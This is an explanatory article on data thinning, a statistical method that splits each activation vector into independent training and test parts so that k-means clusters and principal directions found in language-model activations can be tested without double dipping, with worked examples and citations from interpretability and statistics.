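# Data thinning as a test of clusters and principal directions in model activations

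## What goes wrong when the same activations are used to find a pattern and to confirm it?

Data thinning is a statistical method for testing a pattern when the only data available are those used to find it. The analyst uses calibrated random noise to split each observation into two parts that sum to the original and, under certain assumptions, are independent of each other. The analyst then looks for a pattern in one part and tests it on the other. *Data thinning for convolution-closed distributions* (Neufeld, Dharamshi and colleagues, 2023) sets out a general form of the method and applies it to measurements of gene activity in single cells.

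AI interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, has a similar need. Researchers often collect a large table of a model's internal numbers, run an algorithm that sorts the rows into groups or finds the main directions, and then describe those groups and directions as facts about the model. How far these descriptions can be trusted depends partly on which data the researchers used to check them.

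### Activations, clusters and principal directions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer, the model represents each token by a list of numbers, usually thousands, called its activations. A researcher who records activations for many tokens, sentences or prompts can arrange them in an activation matrix X, a table with n rows, one per item, and d columns, one per coordinate of the model's internal state. The table is too large to read by eye, so most analyses begin by simplifying it.

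One common tool is k-means clustering. The analyst picks a number k, and the algorithm looks for k points, the cluster centres a₁, …, aₖ, that make the total squared distance from each row to its nearest centre as small as possible:

W = Σᵢ minⱼ ‖xᵢ − aⱼ‖²

Each row then takes the label of its nearest centre. An analyst who asks for twelve clusters gets twelve, even if the activations contain no groups.

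Principal components analysis (PCA) looks for directions instead of groups. It subtracts the average row and finds the direction in d-dimensional space along which the rows vary most. It then finds the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. Each row gets a coordinate on each direction, and each direction accounts for a share of the total variance. PCA, too, always returns a first component, whatever the data.

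It is easy to read too much into the share of variance that the first components explain. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) applied PCA to sets of six vectors, one per emotion. Six points span at most five dimensions once their mean is subtracted, and the first two components explained 55–75% of the variance, compared with 40% if the variance were evenly spread. But the two largest of five shares always add up to at least 40%, so any six vectors, even random ones, would match or exceed that baseline. The paper's comparison with human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is provides better evidence, because the ratings did not come from the activations. They correlated with the first component at a median of 0.90, though over only six points.

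Okcu, Wang and colleagues used both tools in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (October 2026). They had an open-weight model, gpt-oss-20b, reason about moves in a small grid world. They averaged the activations over each sentence of its reasoning, which gave vectors of 2,880 numbers, and took a sample of 25,000 sentences. They then reduced the vectors to 100 components with PCA and sorted them into 12 clusters with k-means. Some clusters were more common around the point where the model's preferred move stopped changing. One, for example, covered 14.0% of the sentences at that point and 5.9% of sentences at matching positions elsewhere in the same decisions. The researchers concluded that patterns in the hidden states change as a decision forms.

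Their comparison is not circular, because the timing of the decision came from the model's answers and not from the clustering. It supports the claim that the activations carry information about the decision, but it leaves open whether the sentences fall into twelve kinds, or into any kinds at all. If the activations formed one smooth cloud that drifted as the model approached its decision, k-means would still cut the cloud into twelve cells, and some cells would fill up while others emptied. Showing that the groups exist requires a different test, and the most obvious one is badly misleading.

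### Double dipping

Suppose we run k-means on activations and then test whether two of the clusters have different means. The test is misleading because k-means forms clusters so that they are far apart. Statisticians call this double dipping, which means using the same data to choose a hypothesis and to test it as if it had been chosen in advance.

The size of the error is easy to work out in one dimension. If we draw 200 numbers from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, they all come from a single population. K-means with two clusters will still split them close to zero, with about 100 on each side.

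The positive half of a standard normal has mean √(2/π), or about 0.80, and the negative half has mean −0.80, so the two "clusters" differ by about 1.6. Each half has variance 1 − 2/π, or about 0.36, and a standard deviation of about 0.60. With 100 points in each half, the standard error of the difference between the means is 0.60 × √(1/100 + 1/100), or about 0.085. Dividing 1.6 by 0.085 gives a t statistic close to 19, where about 2 is usually enough to declare a difference. The corresponding p-value is around 10⁻⁴⁵.

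The t statistic is calculated correctly, but its reference distribution wrongly assumes that the labels were fixed before the data were seen. If they had been, the difference between the means of two groups of 100 would scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.14. When the labels depend on the data, pure noise produces a gap of about 1.6 every time. The cut also shrinks the spread inside each group from 1 to 0.6, which inflates the statistic further.

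More data makes this worse. The gap stays at 1.6 while the standard error shrinks, so t grows with the square root of the sample size. With 20,000 draws from the same bell curve, t would be about 187. Activation matrices often have that many rows.

Other common checks fail on the same example. The two clusters "explain" 64% of the variance, and rerunning k-means from a different random start gives nearly the same split. Papers often check stability in this way. *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (2026), for instance, clustered emotion representations from seven models and repeated the analysis with nearby layers, three random seeds and five values of k from 7 to 35. Related emotions still shared clusters more often than unrelated ones did. That finding is informative because the emotion labels came from outside the clustering. But the reruns all draw on the same representations,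 so they show that the result does not depend on one setting of the algorithm, not that there are separate groups.

*Inference conditional on selection* (Neufeld, Perry and Witten, 2026), a review of methods for testing hypotheses that the data suggested, traces concern about this practice back to at least the 1940s. It quotes the statistician Leo Breiman, who in 1992 called the practice "a quiet scandal in the statistical community", and cites recent reports of it in neuroscience, genomics and ecology. In an interpretability example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), principal components of a network with random weights "correlated" with the sentiment of film reviews because the analysis deliberately did not correct for the number of components tried.

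The review also measures the damage by simulation. A 90% confidence interval should contain the true value in 90% of datasets. Neufeld, Perry and Witten computed ordinary 90% intervals after three kinds of selection, with 2,000 simulated datasets for each level of signal, and counted how often the intervals succeeded:

| What the data selected | No signal | Medium signal | Strong signal |
|---|---|---|---|
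| The largest of 100 measurements | 0.0085 | 0.779 | 0.888 |
| The higher of two regions found by a regression tree | 0.358 | 0.887 | 0.910 |
| Two k-means clusters | 0.370 | 0.858 | 0.906 |

In the clustering simulation, each dataset had 200 rows and 20 columns, with noise of variance 1. Without signal, all rows had the same mean. With signal, the first 80 rows had higher means in the first five columns, by 2 in the medium setting and by 4 in the strong one. After running k-means with k = 2, the simulation computed an interval for the difference between the two clusters in the first column. It then checked whether the interval contained the true difference between the means of the rows that k-means had put in each cluster.

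With no signal, that true difference is always zero, and the interval excluded it in 63% of datasets, so a test at the 10% level would have given a false positive that often. The bell-curve example is worse, because the interval there extends only about 0.23 to either side of a gap of 1.6 and so almost never includes zero. The review's figure is lower because k-means in 20 columns splits the cloud at an angle to the column axes, and only part of the artificial gap shows up in any single column. In an activation matrix with thousands of columns, each column would show even less of it. But a researcher who tests along the line joining the two cluster centres would still see the whole gap.

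Coverage recovers as the signal gets stronger because the noise has less effect on the labels. In the strong setting, the centres of the two groups lie nearly nine noise standard deviations apart. K-means finds the true groups in almost every dataset, so the labels are nearly the same as if they had been fixed in advance, and the ordinary interval is nearly right. In the medium setting, the centres are about 4.5 standard deviations apart. The noise moves a few rows near the boundary into the other group, and coverage falls a little short.

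It is hard to know whether clusters are clear enough for this to be reassuring. A t statistic of 19 would ordinarily count as overwhelming evidence of a strong signal, but data from a single bell curve can produce one when the same data are used to find the clusters and to test them.

Average coverage can also hide when an interval fails. In another of the review's simulations, one candidate had a true mean of 4, the others had a mean of 0, and the analyst reported an interval for whichever had the largest observed value. The ordinary 90% interval contained the selected candidate's true mean 85.2% of the time overall, but coverage was 93.6% when the candidate with the mean of 4 was selected and zero when any other was. Neufeld and colleagues therefore argue that an interval should be reliable given the particular selection that the data produced, because otherwise an analyst who picks the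 wrong candidate will also be wrong about its value.

A standard correction for multiple comparisons could in principle repair the cluster test, since k-means in effect picks one comparison out of many. But there are 2¹⁹⁹ − 1 ways to divide 200 rows into two groups. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of possible comparisons, would widen the interval in the bell-curve example from about ±0.23 to about ±2.3. This would remove the false discovery but also most true ones, since even a real gap of two standard deviations would no longer be detected.

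### Why splitting the rows does not rescue clusters

The usual remedy for double dipping is sample splitting, in which the analyst searches for a pattern in some of the rows (the training set) and tests it on the rest (the test set). If the rows are independent, the noise that influenced the search is absent from the test. This works well for a pattern like "these three variables predict the outcome", because the test rows have their own values of the variables and the outcome.

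Splitting the rows into training and test sets does not solve this problem for clusters. K-means run on the training rows labels only those rows, so the test set has no groups to compare. Giving each test row the label of its nearest training centre brings the problem back, because the row's values are then used both to choose its label and to compare the groups.

Splitting the bell-curve draws into training and test sets does little to prevent the false result. Suppose 100 draws go in each set. K-means on the training draws puts its centres near −0.8 and 0.8. Assigning each test draw to the nearer centre cuts the test set at about zero, and the two halves again have means about 1.6 apart. The t statistic drops from about 19 to about 13, but only because the test set has half as many draws as the full sample. According to the review by Neufeld and colleagues, this point still causes confusion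 in the scientific literature. Because the split looks careful, it can make a researcher more confident in a false result than they would be without it.

Another approach is to test how well the clusters "predict" new rows, without comparing the groups. The analyst measures the average squared distance from each test row to the nearest training centre and chooses the k that makes it smallest. In supervised learning, held-out error of this kind usually stops falling once the model becomes too complex, but distance to the nearest centre mostly keeps falling as k grows, because more centres cover any cloud of points more finely, whether or not it contains clusters. For a large sample from a single standard normal, the best centres give an average squared distance of 1.00 with one cluster, 0.36 with two, 0.19 with three, 0.12 with four and 0.08 with five, and the figures are practically the same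 on fresh draws.

Fu and Perry (2017), in *Estimating the number of clusters using cross-validation*, attribute the difficulty to the lack of an outcome variable, which leaves clustering with no natural division between columns that predict and columns to be predicted. They note that when the same columns both assign a row to a cluster and measure the error, the error always falls as the number of clusters, k, grows. (In practice there are exceptions, because with few training rows and many columns the extra centres can fit so much noise that the distance on held-out rows rises.) Fu and Perry are also wary of the popular method of plotting the distance against k and looking for an "elbow" where the curve flattens, since the analyst has to locate the bend by eye, and they give a case where the method fails.

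Reusing all the data is no better. In their thinning paper, Neufeld and colleagues simulated data with 4 or 10 true clusters, then fitted and scored clusters on the same data. The loss, averaged over 2,000 datasets, kept falling as the number of fitted clusters, k, rose past the true number.

The same paper explains more generally that splitting rows cannot work when a claim contains a separate unknown for every row. A clustering of n rows assigns n labels, and a low-dimensional map assigns n sets of coordinates. The training rows contain no information about a test row's label, and there is no second measurement of a training row to test its label against. Claims of this type include "these two prompts belong to the same group" and "this persona lies at the far end of the map".

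Splitting the rows does expose the artefact when the claim is about how much a population of prompts varies along a direction. Suppose a researcher finds a first principal component v in the activations from one set of prompts and proposes that prompts of this kind vary a great deal along v. Because v is a fixed list of d numbers, the researcher can run the model on fresh prompts, project the new activations onto v and measure how much they vary. In a table of pure noise with 200 rows and 20 columns of variance 1, the first component typically has a variance of about 1.65 on the rows that produced it. On fresh rows its variance is about 1, the same as any other direction.

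Some interpretability work already has this form. In *Valence–Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) used 211,000 emotion-labelled texts to build two axes in a model's activations, one for how pleasant an emotion is and one for how intense. They constructed these axes from leading principal components, guided by the model's own ratings, and then compared words' positions along them with human ratings of 44,000 words. They didn't use the human ratings to build the axes, so the correlation they report is evidence that the axes are meaningful beyond the texts used to build them.

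*The Assistant Axis* (2026) is a more mixed case. It describes the first principal component of vectors for many roles that a model can play, which appears to measure how close each role is to the model's default assistant character. As a cross-check, the researchers subtracted the average role vector from the default assistant's activation. The result had a cosine similarity above 0.60 with the first component at every layer of three models (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). Both calculations use the same role vectors, so their agreement is not a test on new data. Such a test would be easy to arrange because anyone can write more roles. The researchers recommend the subtraction for other models, since their first component may not be this axis.

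### When there are no held-out data

Researchers can usually test a claim about a direction on new data by running more prompts through the model, which yields thousands of new activation vectors in minutes. New data is harder to get in biology, where single-cell sequencing normally destroys the cell and a new sample may require a new donor. Interpretability researchers should therefore consider collecting a new test set before using a statistical method to create one from existing data.

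Some datasets already contain every item that exists, so no new items can serve as a test set. For example, a model's vocabulary has a fixed number of tokens, each with one stored vector (its embedding). A model also has a fixed number of attention heads, the components that move information between tokens.

Lists that researchers draw up themselves can be just as closed. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) found internal representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and *The Psychology of an AI Hacker* (2026) used PCA to map 171 such concepts. A 172nd concept would be irrelevant to a claim about how these 171 are arranged.

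A very small set of vectors is hard to split into one part for finding a pattern and another for testing it. *Under Pressure* (2026) ran PCA and k-means on seven vectors, one for each emotional framing of a prompt. The first component explained 59.5% of the variance, and k-means with k = 2 separated pressure, urgency, approval, shame and threat from curiosity and encouragement. The first component also had a cosine similarity of 0.951 with a hand-made negative-versus-positive direction, but some agreement was likely because that direction was an average over five of the same seven vectors. The paper calls its map exploratory, which seems right, since half of the seven vectors would be only three or four, too few to find a pattern in or to test one.

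Some closed lists can be measured again, although a vocabulary's embeddings cannot. Each of the 171 emotion vectors, for example, is an average over the activations from a set of stories, so new stories about the same emotions would give a second measurement of every vector. Statisticians call such repeated measurements replicates.

Researchers may also be unable to collect fresh data because they do not have access to the model. A company may withdraw a model from service, or a research group may share its stored activations without the model that produced them. Researchers can then analyse only the activations already stored.

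Collecting new prompts does not help when the question is about particular rows, such as which transcripts from an incident belong together or where one prompt lies relative to the others. Running the same prompts through the same model again does not help either, because it returns the same vectors apart from small numerical differences. To test a row's label or coordinate, the researcher needs two independent measurements of that row, and data thinning is a way to construct them from one.

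## How does data thinning divide an activation vector into independent parts?

Data thinning starts from an assumption about how each row of the activation matrix arose. The Gaussian version assumes that row i is a fixed vector μᵢ, the row mean, plus Gaussian noise with mean zero and covariance Σ, written xᵢ ~ N(μᵢ, Σ). The d × d matrix Σ holds the variance of the noise in each coordinate and the covariance between each pair of coordinates. Real clusters and directions are patterns among the row means, but the analyst sees only the xᵢ, so the noise also affects the results of k-means and PCA.

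The analyst does not need to know the row means, which may all differ, but must know the covariance Σ. This requirement is harder to meet for activations than for most data.

### The Gaussian recipe

The analyst picks a thinning fraction ε between 0 and 1 and then does the following for each row x:

1. Draw X⁽¹⁾ from N(εx, ε(1 − ε)Σ).
2. Set X⁽²⁾ = x − X⁽¹⁾.

X⁽¹⁾ is the training part and X⁽²⁾ is the test part. Both have d coordinates, so the result is two tables the same size as the original. An equivalent way to make the draw is to generate a noise vector w from N(0, Σ), independently of x, and compute

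X⁽¹⁾ = εx + √(ε(1 − ε)) w

X⁽²⁾ = (1 − ε)x − √(ε(1 − ε)) w

This form makes the proof short. Because w has mean zero, the two parts have means εμ and (1 − ε)μ. Because x and w are independent and both have covariance Σ,

Cov(X⁽¹⁾) = ε²Σ + ε(1 − ε)Σ = εΣ

Cov(X⁽²⁾) = (1 − ε)²Σ + ε(1 − ε)Σ = (1 − ε)Σ

Cov(X⁽¹⁾, X⁽²⁾) = ε(1 − ε)Σ − ε(1 − ε)Σ = 0

If two variables are jointly Gaussian and have zero covariance, they are independent, though this isn't true of variables in general. X⁽¹⁾ and X⁽²⁾ are jointly Gaussian because both are linear combinations of x and w, so their zero covariance makes them independent.

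Suppose a single activation has the value x = 3, the noise variance is 4 and ε = 0.5. The analyst draws X⁽¹⁾ from a normal distribution with mean 1.5 and variance 0.5 × 0.5 × 4 = 1. If the draw is 2.1, X⁽²⁾ is the remainder, 0.9. Another draw might give 0.7 and 2.3.

Data thinning adds noise because simply halving the observed value would leave the two parts dependent. If the observed value is 3 and the true mean is 2, the value contains +1 of noise. Splitting it into 1.5 and 1.5 would put +0.5 of the same noise in each half, and any false cluster that the noise produced in one half would also appear in the other. Over many datasets, the two halves would have a covariance of ¼ × 4 = 1. The added noise enters the two parts with opposite signs and contributes a covariance of −1, which cancels this exactly.

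Another way to see it is to try to guess X⁽²⁾ from X⁽¹⁾. If X⁽¹⁾ is high, x might have been high, so X⁽²⁾ is probably high too. Or the added noise might have been positive, so X⁽²⁾ is probably low. These two possibilities balance only when the added noise has the right variance, and then X⁽¹⁾ doesn't help us guess X⁽²⁾.

After thinning, k-means on the training parts gives every row a label. Each row's test part is independent of its training part, so the labelled groups can be compared on the test parts.

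### Earlier uses of the same split

Several groups of statisticians used this Gaussian split before Neufeld and colleagues extended it to other distributions. They usually wrote it differently. Draw z from N(0, Σ), choose a number τ > 0, and compute

U = x + τz

V = x − z/τ

The covariance of U and V is Σ − Σ = 0, so U and V are also independent. Both have mean μ, and their covariances are (1 + τ²)Σ and (1 + 1/τ²)Σ. Neufeld and colleagues point out that this construction is data thinning with a different scaling. If ε = 1/(1 + τ²), then ετ and (1 − ε)/τ both equal √(ε(1 − ε)), so εU is X⁽¹⁾ and (1 − ε)V is X⁽²⁾ whenever z and w are the same noise vector. In the example above, τ = 1 and z = 1.2 give U = 4.2 and V = 1.8, which are twice X⁽¹⁾ = 2.1 and X⁽²⁾ = 0.9. The scaling does not affect k-means or PCA, because multiplying a whole table by a constant leaves its clusters and principal directions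 unchanged.

The idea of choosing a hypothesis on a deliberately noisy copy of the data comes from Tian and Taylor's *Selective inference with a randomized response* (2015). They took it partly from differential privacy, which adds noise to data to protect individuals, and found that tests were more powerful after this kind of selection. Rasines and Young (2021), in *Splitting strategies for post-selection inference*, used the noisy copy U to choose variables for a regression and the independent vector V to draw conclusions about them. Oliveira, Lei and Tibshirani (2021), in *Unbiased Risk Estimation in the Normal Means Problem via Coupled Bootstrap Techniques*, used such a pair to estimate a fitted model's error, averaging over many draws of the noise. Their estimate is unbiased for any fitting method, but it applies to a slightly harder problem, with noisier data than the real data.

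Leiner, Duan and colleagues (2021) introduced the approach's other common name, "data fission", in *Data fission*. They call the Gaussian case a "continuous analog" of splitting the rows because it can divide even a single observation, in any proportion. Their definition of fission is broader than thinning because it allows the two parts to be dependent, as long as the analyst knows the form of the dependence. A later commentary, *Discussion of "Data fission"* (Neufeld, Dharamshi and colleagues, 2024), credits Rasines and Young with first proposing the Gaussian split as a general alternative to sample splitting.

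### Other distributions

The Gaussian recipe works because a sum of independent Gaussians is also Gaussian. Other distributions have the same property. A family of distributions F with parameter λ is convolution-closed if adding independent draws from F(λ₁) and F(λ₂) gives a draw from F(λ₁ + λ₂). The Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of independent events, is convolution-closed, so the sum of two independent Poisson counts with means 3 and 4 is a Poisson count with mean 7.

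Neufeld and colleagues use this property in reverse. If x came from F(λ), it could have arisen as the sum of two independent pieces, X′ from F(ελ) and X″ from F((1 − ε)λ). The analyst draws X⁽¹⁾ from the distribution X′ would have had, given that the pieces add up to x, and sets X⁽²⁾ = x − X⁽¹⁾. The resulting two parts are independent.

The proof is adapted from earlier work on time series. The observed x has the same distribution as the sum X′ + X″. Given x, X⁽¹⁾ has the same distribution as X′ does given that X′ + X″ = x. The pair X⁽¹⁾ and x therefore has the same joint distribution as X′ and X′ + X″, so X⁽¹⁾ and X⁽²⁾ have the same joint distribution as X′ and X″. Since X′ and X″ are independent, X⁽¹⁾ and X⁽²⁾ are too.

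The conditional draw takes a familiar form in several common families:

| Distribution of x | How to draw X⁽¹⁾ | Distribution of X⁽¹⁾ | What the analyst must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ | From N(εx, ε(1 − ε)Σ) | Gaussian with mean εμ and covariance εΣ | Σ |
| Poisson with mean λ | Keep each of the x counts with probability ε | Poisson with mean ελ | Nothing |
| Gamma with shape α and rate β | Multiply x by a draw from Beta(εα, (1 − ε)α) | Gamma with shape εα and rate β | α |
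| Negative binomial with size r and probability p | From a beta-binomial with x trials and parameters εr and (1 − ε)r | Negative binomial with size εr and probability p | r |

Data thinning is easiest to picture with Poisson counts. If a sequencing machine counts ten RNA molecules from one gene in one cell, the analyst tosses a coin for each molecule to put it in the training or test part. The analyst doesn't need to know the noise level, because the variance of a Poisson count equals its mean. Negative binomial counts vary more than Poisson counts, and the analyst must know the parameter r, which determines how much more. Thinning also works for the gamma distribution, which describes positive quantities.

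The same reasoning explains why Gaussian thinning does not require knowing μ. Given that X′ + X″ = x, the mean of X′ is εμ + ε(x − μ) = εx, so μ cancels. The variance, ε(1 − ε)Σ, still depends on Σ.

Activations are usually continuous and can be positive or negative, so the Gaussian recipe is the natural one to try, but whether they are close enough to Gaussian is an empirical question.

### Sample splitting as a kind of thinning

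Dharamshi, Neufeld and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized data thinning using sufficient statistics*, asked what makes this kind of split possible. They no longer required the parts to add up to x, only that the parts be independent, that a known function T recover x exactly from them, and that the analyst be able to draw them from x without knowing the parameter of interest, θ.

They proved that T must then be a sufficient statistic, a summary that contains all the information in the data about θ. Once the summary is fixed, the distribution of the remaining detail does not depend on θ. When the noise covariance is known, the sum of two independent Gaussian parts with means εμ and (1 − ε)μ is sufficient for μ. An analyst who has only the sum can therefore fill in the remaining detail with computer-generated noise.

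The result also gives a way to find new splits. If an analyst starts with independent parts and works out a sufficient statistic for them, the distribution of that statistic can be thinned. For example, suppose x is equally likely to take any value between 0 and an unknown maximum θ. The sufficient statistic here is the larger of the two parts. The analyst tosses a coin to decide which part will equal x, then sets the other to x multiplied by a draw from Beta(½, 1).

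Sample splitting fits the same definition. If the n rows are independent draws from a single, completely unknown distribution, their order carries no information about that distribution, so the sorted list of rows is a sufficient statistic. Given that list, every division of the rows into training and test sets of fixed sizes is equally likely, so thinning splits the rows at random, as ordinary sample splitting does.

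Sample splitting assumes that all rows have the same distribution, which can take any form. Gaussian thinning allows each row to have its own mean but requires Gaussian noise with a known covariance. A claim that particular prompts belong together is about the means of particular rows, so it requires assumptions like those of Gaussian thinning.

Dharamshi and colleagues tested their approach on wind speeds from Claremorris, Ireland. They modelled the day-to-day changes as Gaussian with mean zero and looked for dates when the variance shifted. Because only the variance was unknown, they thinned the squared values, which follow a gamma distribution with shape ½. When they found and tested the shifts on the same data, nearly half had p-values below 0.05. When they found the shifts in one part and tested them on the other, only 3 of 53 did. Some of this drop must come from having less information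 for the test, but in their simulations only the same-data approach produced too many false positives, so they believe most of the original findings were spurious.

Some distributions cannot be thinned. The simplest example is a Bernoulli variable, which is either 0 or 1. For this family, the theory requires x to be a sum of independent quantities, one computed from each part, but the sum of two independent quantities that can each take at least two values can take at least three. According to the 2024 commentary by Neufeld and colleagues, a single Gaussian value also has no independent split if its mean and variance are both unknown. The analyst must therefore get Σ from somewhere other than the row to be split.

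Data fission is still possible in these cases because it allows dependent parts, but the test must then use the distribution of the second part given the first. In a simulation from the same commentary, with 50 variables that were all unrelated to a yes-or-no outcome, an analysis that ignored the dependence failed to control false positives. Including the dependence fixed the problem. The commentary also proves that when independent and dependent splits are both available and give the same information to the training part, the independent split is at least as efficient for the test.

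### How ε divides the information

Fisher information measures how precisely data can estimate an unknown quantity. For the mean μ of a Gaussian, it is one divided by the variance of the best unbiased estimate. Given a single value x with noise variance σ², that estimate is x itself, so the Fisher information about μ is 1/σ².

After thinning, X⁽¹⁾/ε also estimates μ, but with variance σ²/ε, so the training part has information ε/σ² about μ. The test part has (1 − ε)/σ². The two add up to 1/σ², so thinning divides the information without losing any. Neufeld and colleagues proved that the same division holds in every convolution-closed family, for any parameter that isn't needed to make the split. In the worked example, the original value estimates μ with variance 4, and each part, once doubled, estimates it with variance 8.

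Data thinning makes cluster analysis harder because the groups overlap more in each part than in the original table. If two cluster centres lie D noise standard deviations apart in the original table, they lie √ε × D apart in the training part and √(1 − ε) × D apart in the test part. Centres that start 4.5 standard deviations apart end up 3.2 apart in both parts if ε = 0.5. If ε = 0.8, they are 4.0 apart in the training part and 2.0 apart in the test part.

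The best division depends on whether finding the clusters or testing them is harder. K-means assigns each row individually, so noise in a row can easily put it in the wrong group. Comparing the means of two clusters averages the noise over many rows, so even a modest separation can be easy to detect. This is a reason to give the training part the larger share when a table has thousands of rows.

Simulations by Neufeld and colleagues show that finding weak structure requires a large ε. In their data with 4 or 10 true clusters, thinning with ε = 0.5 gave the lowest average loss at the correct number of clusters. The same ε failed on a table of binomial counts with ten true principal components, because the training part had too little information to reveal the weakest components. Raising ε to 0.8 solved this. As ε approached 1, performance fell in every setting because the test part had too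 little information.

Kawano, Parker and Li (2026), in *On Data Thinning for Model Validation in Small Area Estimation*, studied the choice of ε more formally. They used a version of a model fitted to the training part to predict how well the model would perform on the full data. A small ε makes the training data noisier, which favours simple models over complex ones. In simulated surveys of employment across 281 areas of California, with ε below 0.5 they chose models with 7 to 12 too few components on average. A large ε reduces this bias but makes the error estimate unstable. In the simplest case they analyse, where the estimate of each mean is the rescaled training value, the variance of the error estimate is proportional to 1/(ε²(1 − ε)²), so it is about 2.4 times as large at ε = 0.8 as at 0.5, and nearly 8 times as large at 0.9. They recommend a value between 0.5 and 0.7.

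That range comes from smoothing survey estimates and may not suit activations, but the bias towards simple models probably applies to them too. A small ε makes the groups in the training part harder to separate, so an analyst who uses thinning to choose k will tend to choose too few clusters.

When all the rows have the same distribution, sample splitting with a fraction ε of the rows in the training set divides the information in the same proportions as thinning. Neufeld and colleagues showed this in a regression with 100 rows and 20 variables, where the two methods found and confirmed the true effects about equally often. Thinning did better when one row out of 42 contained most of the information, because sample splitting has to put that row entirely in one set, leaving little information in the other, whereas thinning puts part of the row's information in each. Rasines and Young had already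 proved more generally that their randomised split gives shorter confidence intervals, on average, than a random division of the rows whenever some rows are more informative than others.

### Several folds and repeated splits

A single split depends on one draw of the noise, so two analysts with the same table may get different answers. One remedy is to divide each row into M independent parts, or folds, with shares ε₁, …, ε_M that add up to 1. For Gaussian data, the analyst can draw independent noise vectors w₁, …, w_M, where w_m has covariance ε_mΣ, and set

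X⁽ᵐ⁾ = ε_m x + w_m − ε_m(w₁ + … + w_M)

The folds add up to x, and each has mean ε_mμ and covariance ε_mΣ. As in ordinary cross-validation, each fold is the test part once, with the sum of the others as the training part, and the analyst averages the M error estimates. With five equal folds, each training part has 80% of the information. In simulations by Neufeld and colleagues, five folds generally gave the right number of clusters or components more often than a single split with ε = 0.8, except in the ten-cluster data, where the signal was strong enough for a single split.

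The other remedy is to thin the original table several times with fresh noise. Kawano and colleagues found this more effective than using multiple folds for the same amount of computation. Folds must add up to x, so their errors are related once the table is fixed. Repeated splits of a fixed table are independent, so the variance due to splitting is inversely proportional to the number of repeats. In their comparisons, five folds gave error estimates with 23% to 69% more variance than five repeats, and about five repeats were usually enough.

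Error estimates can be averaged over repeated splits, but p-values need more care because the p-values from twenty splits of one table all depend on the same data and do not amount to twenty experiments. Splitting repeatedly until one p-value falls below 0.05 is another form of double dipping. For the wind data, Dharamshi and colleagues thinned 100 times and reported how often each stretch of dates contained a significant change, which shows how much the result depends on the noise.

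### What the guarantee means

Because the parts are independent, the guarantee holds for any training part. An analyst can run k-means on X⁽¹⁾ with several values of k, plot the results and test only the comparison that looks most interesting, without affecting the noise in X⁽²⁾. The guarantee does not cover choices based on the original table x. If the analyst chose k = 12 because twelve clusters looked convincing in x, the noise in the test part has already influenced the choice, since the test part is a piece of x.

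The two parts are independent only over repeated draws of the data, meaning an imagined series of datasets with the same row means but new noise in x and a new split each time. Given the one table that the analyst has, each part determines the other. When x = 3, for example, a training value of 2.1 forces the test value to be 0.9. Kawano and colleagues stress that the parts are perfectly negatively correlated given the observed data.

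A test's false positive rate therefore applies to the series and may differ for any particular table. For example, if we thin the 200 draws from a bell curve with ε = 0.5 and run k-means with two clusters on the training parts, the gap between the two groups' means in the test parts averages zero over many datasets, with a standard deviation of about 0.1. A 5% test gives a false positive when the gap exceeds about 0.2 in either direction, which happens in 5% of datasets.

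About 35% of the variance in that gap comes from the table and the rest from the added noise. If we thinned one table repeatedly, the false positive rate would therefore depend on the table. The rate averages 5% over all tables, but it is about 1.5% for a table whose average gap is zero and 17% or more for about one table in twenty. An analyst can't tell whether their table is one of these, and splitting it again doesn't help because every split starts from the same values.

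## How are k-means clusters tested on the second part?

The analyst runs k-means on the training part only. Each row of the training part belongs to the same prompt or token as the same-numbered row of the test part, so the analyst can copy the cluster labels across without looking at any test values. The analyst can then use the labelled test part to check whether two clusters differ and to help decide how many clusters to use.

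### Comparing two clusters

Suppose clusters A and B contain n_A and n_B rows. The analyst draws a line from the centre of A to the centre of B in the training part and records its direction as a vector v of length 1. In the test part, the analyst averages the rows of each cluster and measures the gap between the two averages along v:

D = v · (mean test row of B − mean test row of A)

The noise in each test row has covariance (1 − ε)Σ, so its variance along v is (1 − ε)vᵀΣv. Averaging over the rows of a cluster divides this by the number of rows, which gives

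Var(D) = (1 − ε) vᵀΣv (1/n_A + 1/n_B)

z = D / √Var(D)

If the row means in A and B have the same average along v, z follows a standard normal distribution, whatever k-means did on the training part. Dividing D by 1 − ε gives the gap in the units of the original activations.

The direction v must come from the training part. If the analyst chose v to point along the gap in the test part, D would be the full length of that gap, which is positive even in pure noise. A test can allow for this by using the distribution of the gap's length, which Nakamura (2026) gives in *Exact Selective Inference for Spectral Clustering via Piecewise-Constant Graph Perturbation* for noise of equal variance in every column. If the clusters don't depend on the data and have equal means, this length divided by the standard error for one column follows a chi distribution with d degrees of freedom.

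However, this test loses power in wide tables. With 2,880 columns, the square of Nakamura's statistic has mean 2,880 and standard deviation 76 when there is no difference. A gap large enough to give z = 5 along a single direction would add only 25 to that mean. Testing along v avoids this problem, but v is an estimate. With few rows and many columns, v may be mostly noise, and the test will then miss real gaps.

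Two simple tables show how the test behaves. Each has 200 rows, one column and noise variance 1, and the analyst thins both with ε = 0.5.

The first table, in which every row mean is zero, repeats the bell-curve example. D has an expected value of 0, and the formula gives a standard error of √(0.5 × (1/100 + 1/100)) = 0.1.

In the second table, half of the row means are −1 and half are 1. In the training part these shrink to −0.5 and 0.5, and the noise has a standard deviation of √0.5, or about 0.71. A cut at zero therefore labels about 76% of the rows correctly, compared with 84% in the original table. Each group in the test part is 76% one kind of row and 24% the other, so the expected value of D is 0.76 − 0.24 = 0.52 and z is about 5.

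Double dipping with the same known noise variance would give a z of about 11 for the first table and 16 for the second, so both would look conclusive. It would also exaggerate the gap between clusters. In the second table, the clusters would appear to differ by 2.3, although their true row means differ by 1.4 on average. The thinned estimate, D/(1 − ε), averages 1.04, which is the true difference between the less accurate groups found in the training part.

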